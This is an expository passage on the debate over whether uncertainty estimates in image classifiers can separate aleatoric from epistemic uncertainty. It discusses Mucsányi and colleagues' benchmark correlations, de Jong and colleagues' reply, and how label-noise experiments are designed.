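Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), concluded that no existing decomposition achieves disentanglement. Without injecting label noise, they applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods and compared the aleatoric and epistemic estimates across test images. They consider a low correlation between the two necessary for disentanglement, but the rank correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

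De Jong and colleagues reply that estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty must be correlated when their causes are. Suppose a training set gives the model few blurred photographs to learn from, and these are so ambiguous that their labels would be hard to predict even with unlimited data. A perfect method would give these photographs high values for both kinds of uncertainty, so correlation alone doesn't prove that a method has failed.

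But Mucsányi and colleagues had already considered that some correlation is unavoidable. On ImageNet, they found a correlation of at most 0.45 between epistemic estimates and disagreement among human annotators, their standard for aleatoric uncertainty. They took this as the unavoidable part, which leaves much of the 0.78 correlation between the two estimates unexplained. The argument by de Jong and colleagues doesn't explain the rest. If each estimate equals the true quantity plus an independent error, the errors can only weaken the correlation, so the estimates could reach 0.78 only if the true uncertainties are correlated at least that strongly.

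The correlation of 0.45 may be too low, however, because both quantities are measured imperfectly. If each measurement had a correlation of 0.76 with the quantity it stands for, a true correlation of 0.78 would appear as 0.45. Human disagreement is also a doubtful standard, because people may disagree about images whose distinguishing features are hard to learn but not ambiguous, as de Jong and colleagues note.

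They also suspect pretraining, because Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks for ImageNet. Toure and Stephens likewise attribute much of the high correlation to the training regime. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because according to de Jong and colleagues, Mucsányi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, and the correlations there were even higher.

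Another possible explanation for the correlation comes from the formula for the epistemic term. If the logits vary by a similar amount for every image, both estimates are largest when the class probabilities are nearly equal and smallest when one class dominates. The estimates would then be correlated across images even if the true uncertainties were unrelated. In that case, the correlation is at least partly a flaw of the estimates, as Mucsányi and colleagues maintain. The cat and dog experiment also supports this view, because injecting aleatoric noise into two classes left the relationship between the estimates unchanged.

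Mucsányi and colleagues see more promise in combining two separate methods. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image lies from the training data in feature space. It recognized corrupted images well, but its estimates had almost no correlation with human disagreement. An ordinary network's uncertainty estimates did correlate with human disagreement, and their correlation with the Mahalanobis estimates was only 0.15. However, the Mahalanobis method had been trained on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger.

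### Noise that differs between images

All the injected flips in these experiments were random or depended only on the true class. Realistic errors can require the aleatoric estimate to fall instead of rise. If all the wrong labels belong to one recognizable group of images, the estimate should reach zero with enough data, even though the model gets that group's true classes wrong. The disentanglement score would penalize this correct estimate because it rewards an aleatoric estimate that rises as accuracy falls.

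Averages also hide errors on individual images, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a tester flips 40% of the labels in a visibly different half of a two-class dataset and none in the other half. For clear images, the correct aleatoric uncertainty is 0.67 nats in the first half and zero in the second. A method that reports 0.34 nats for every image gives the right average but the wrong value for every image. The tester knows each image's flip probability, so a program can calculate the correct value for each image and compare it with the estimate.
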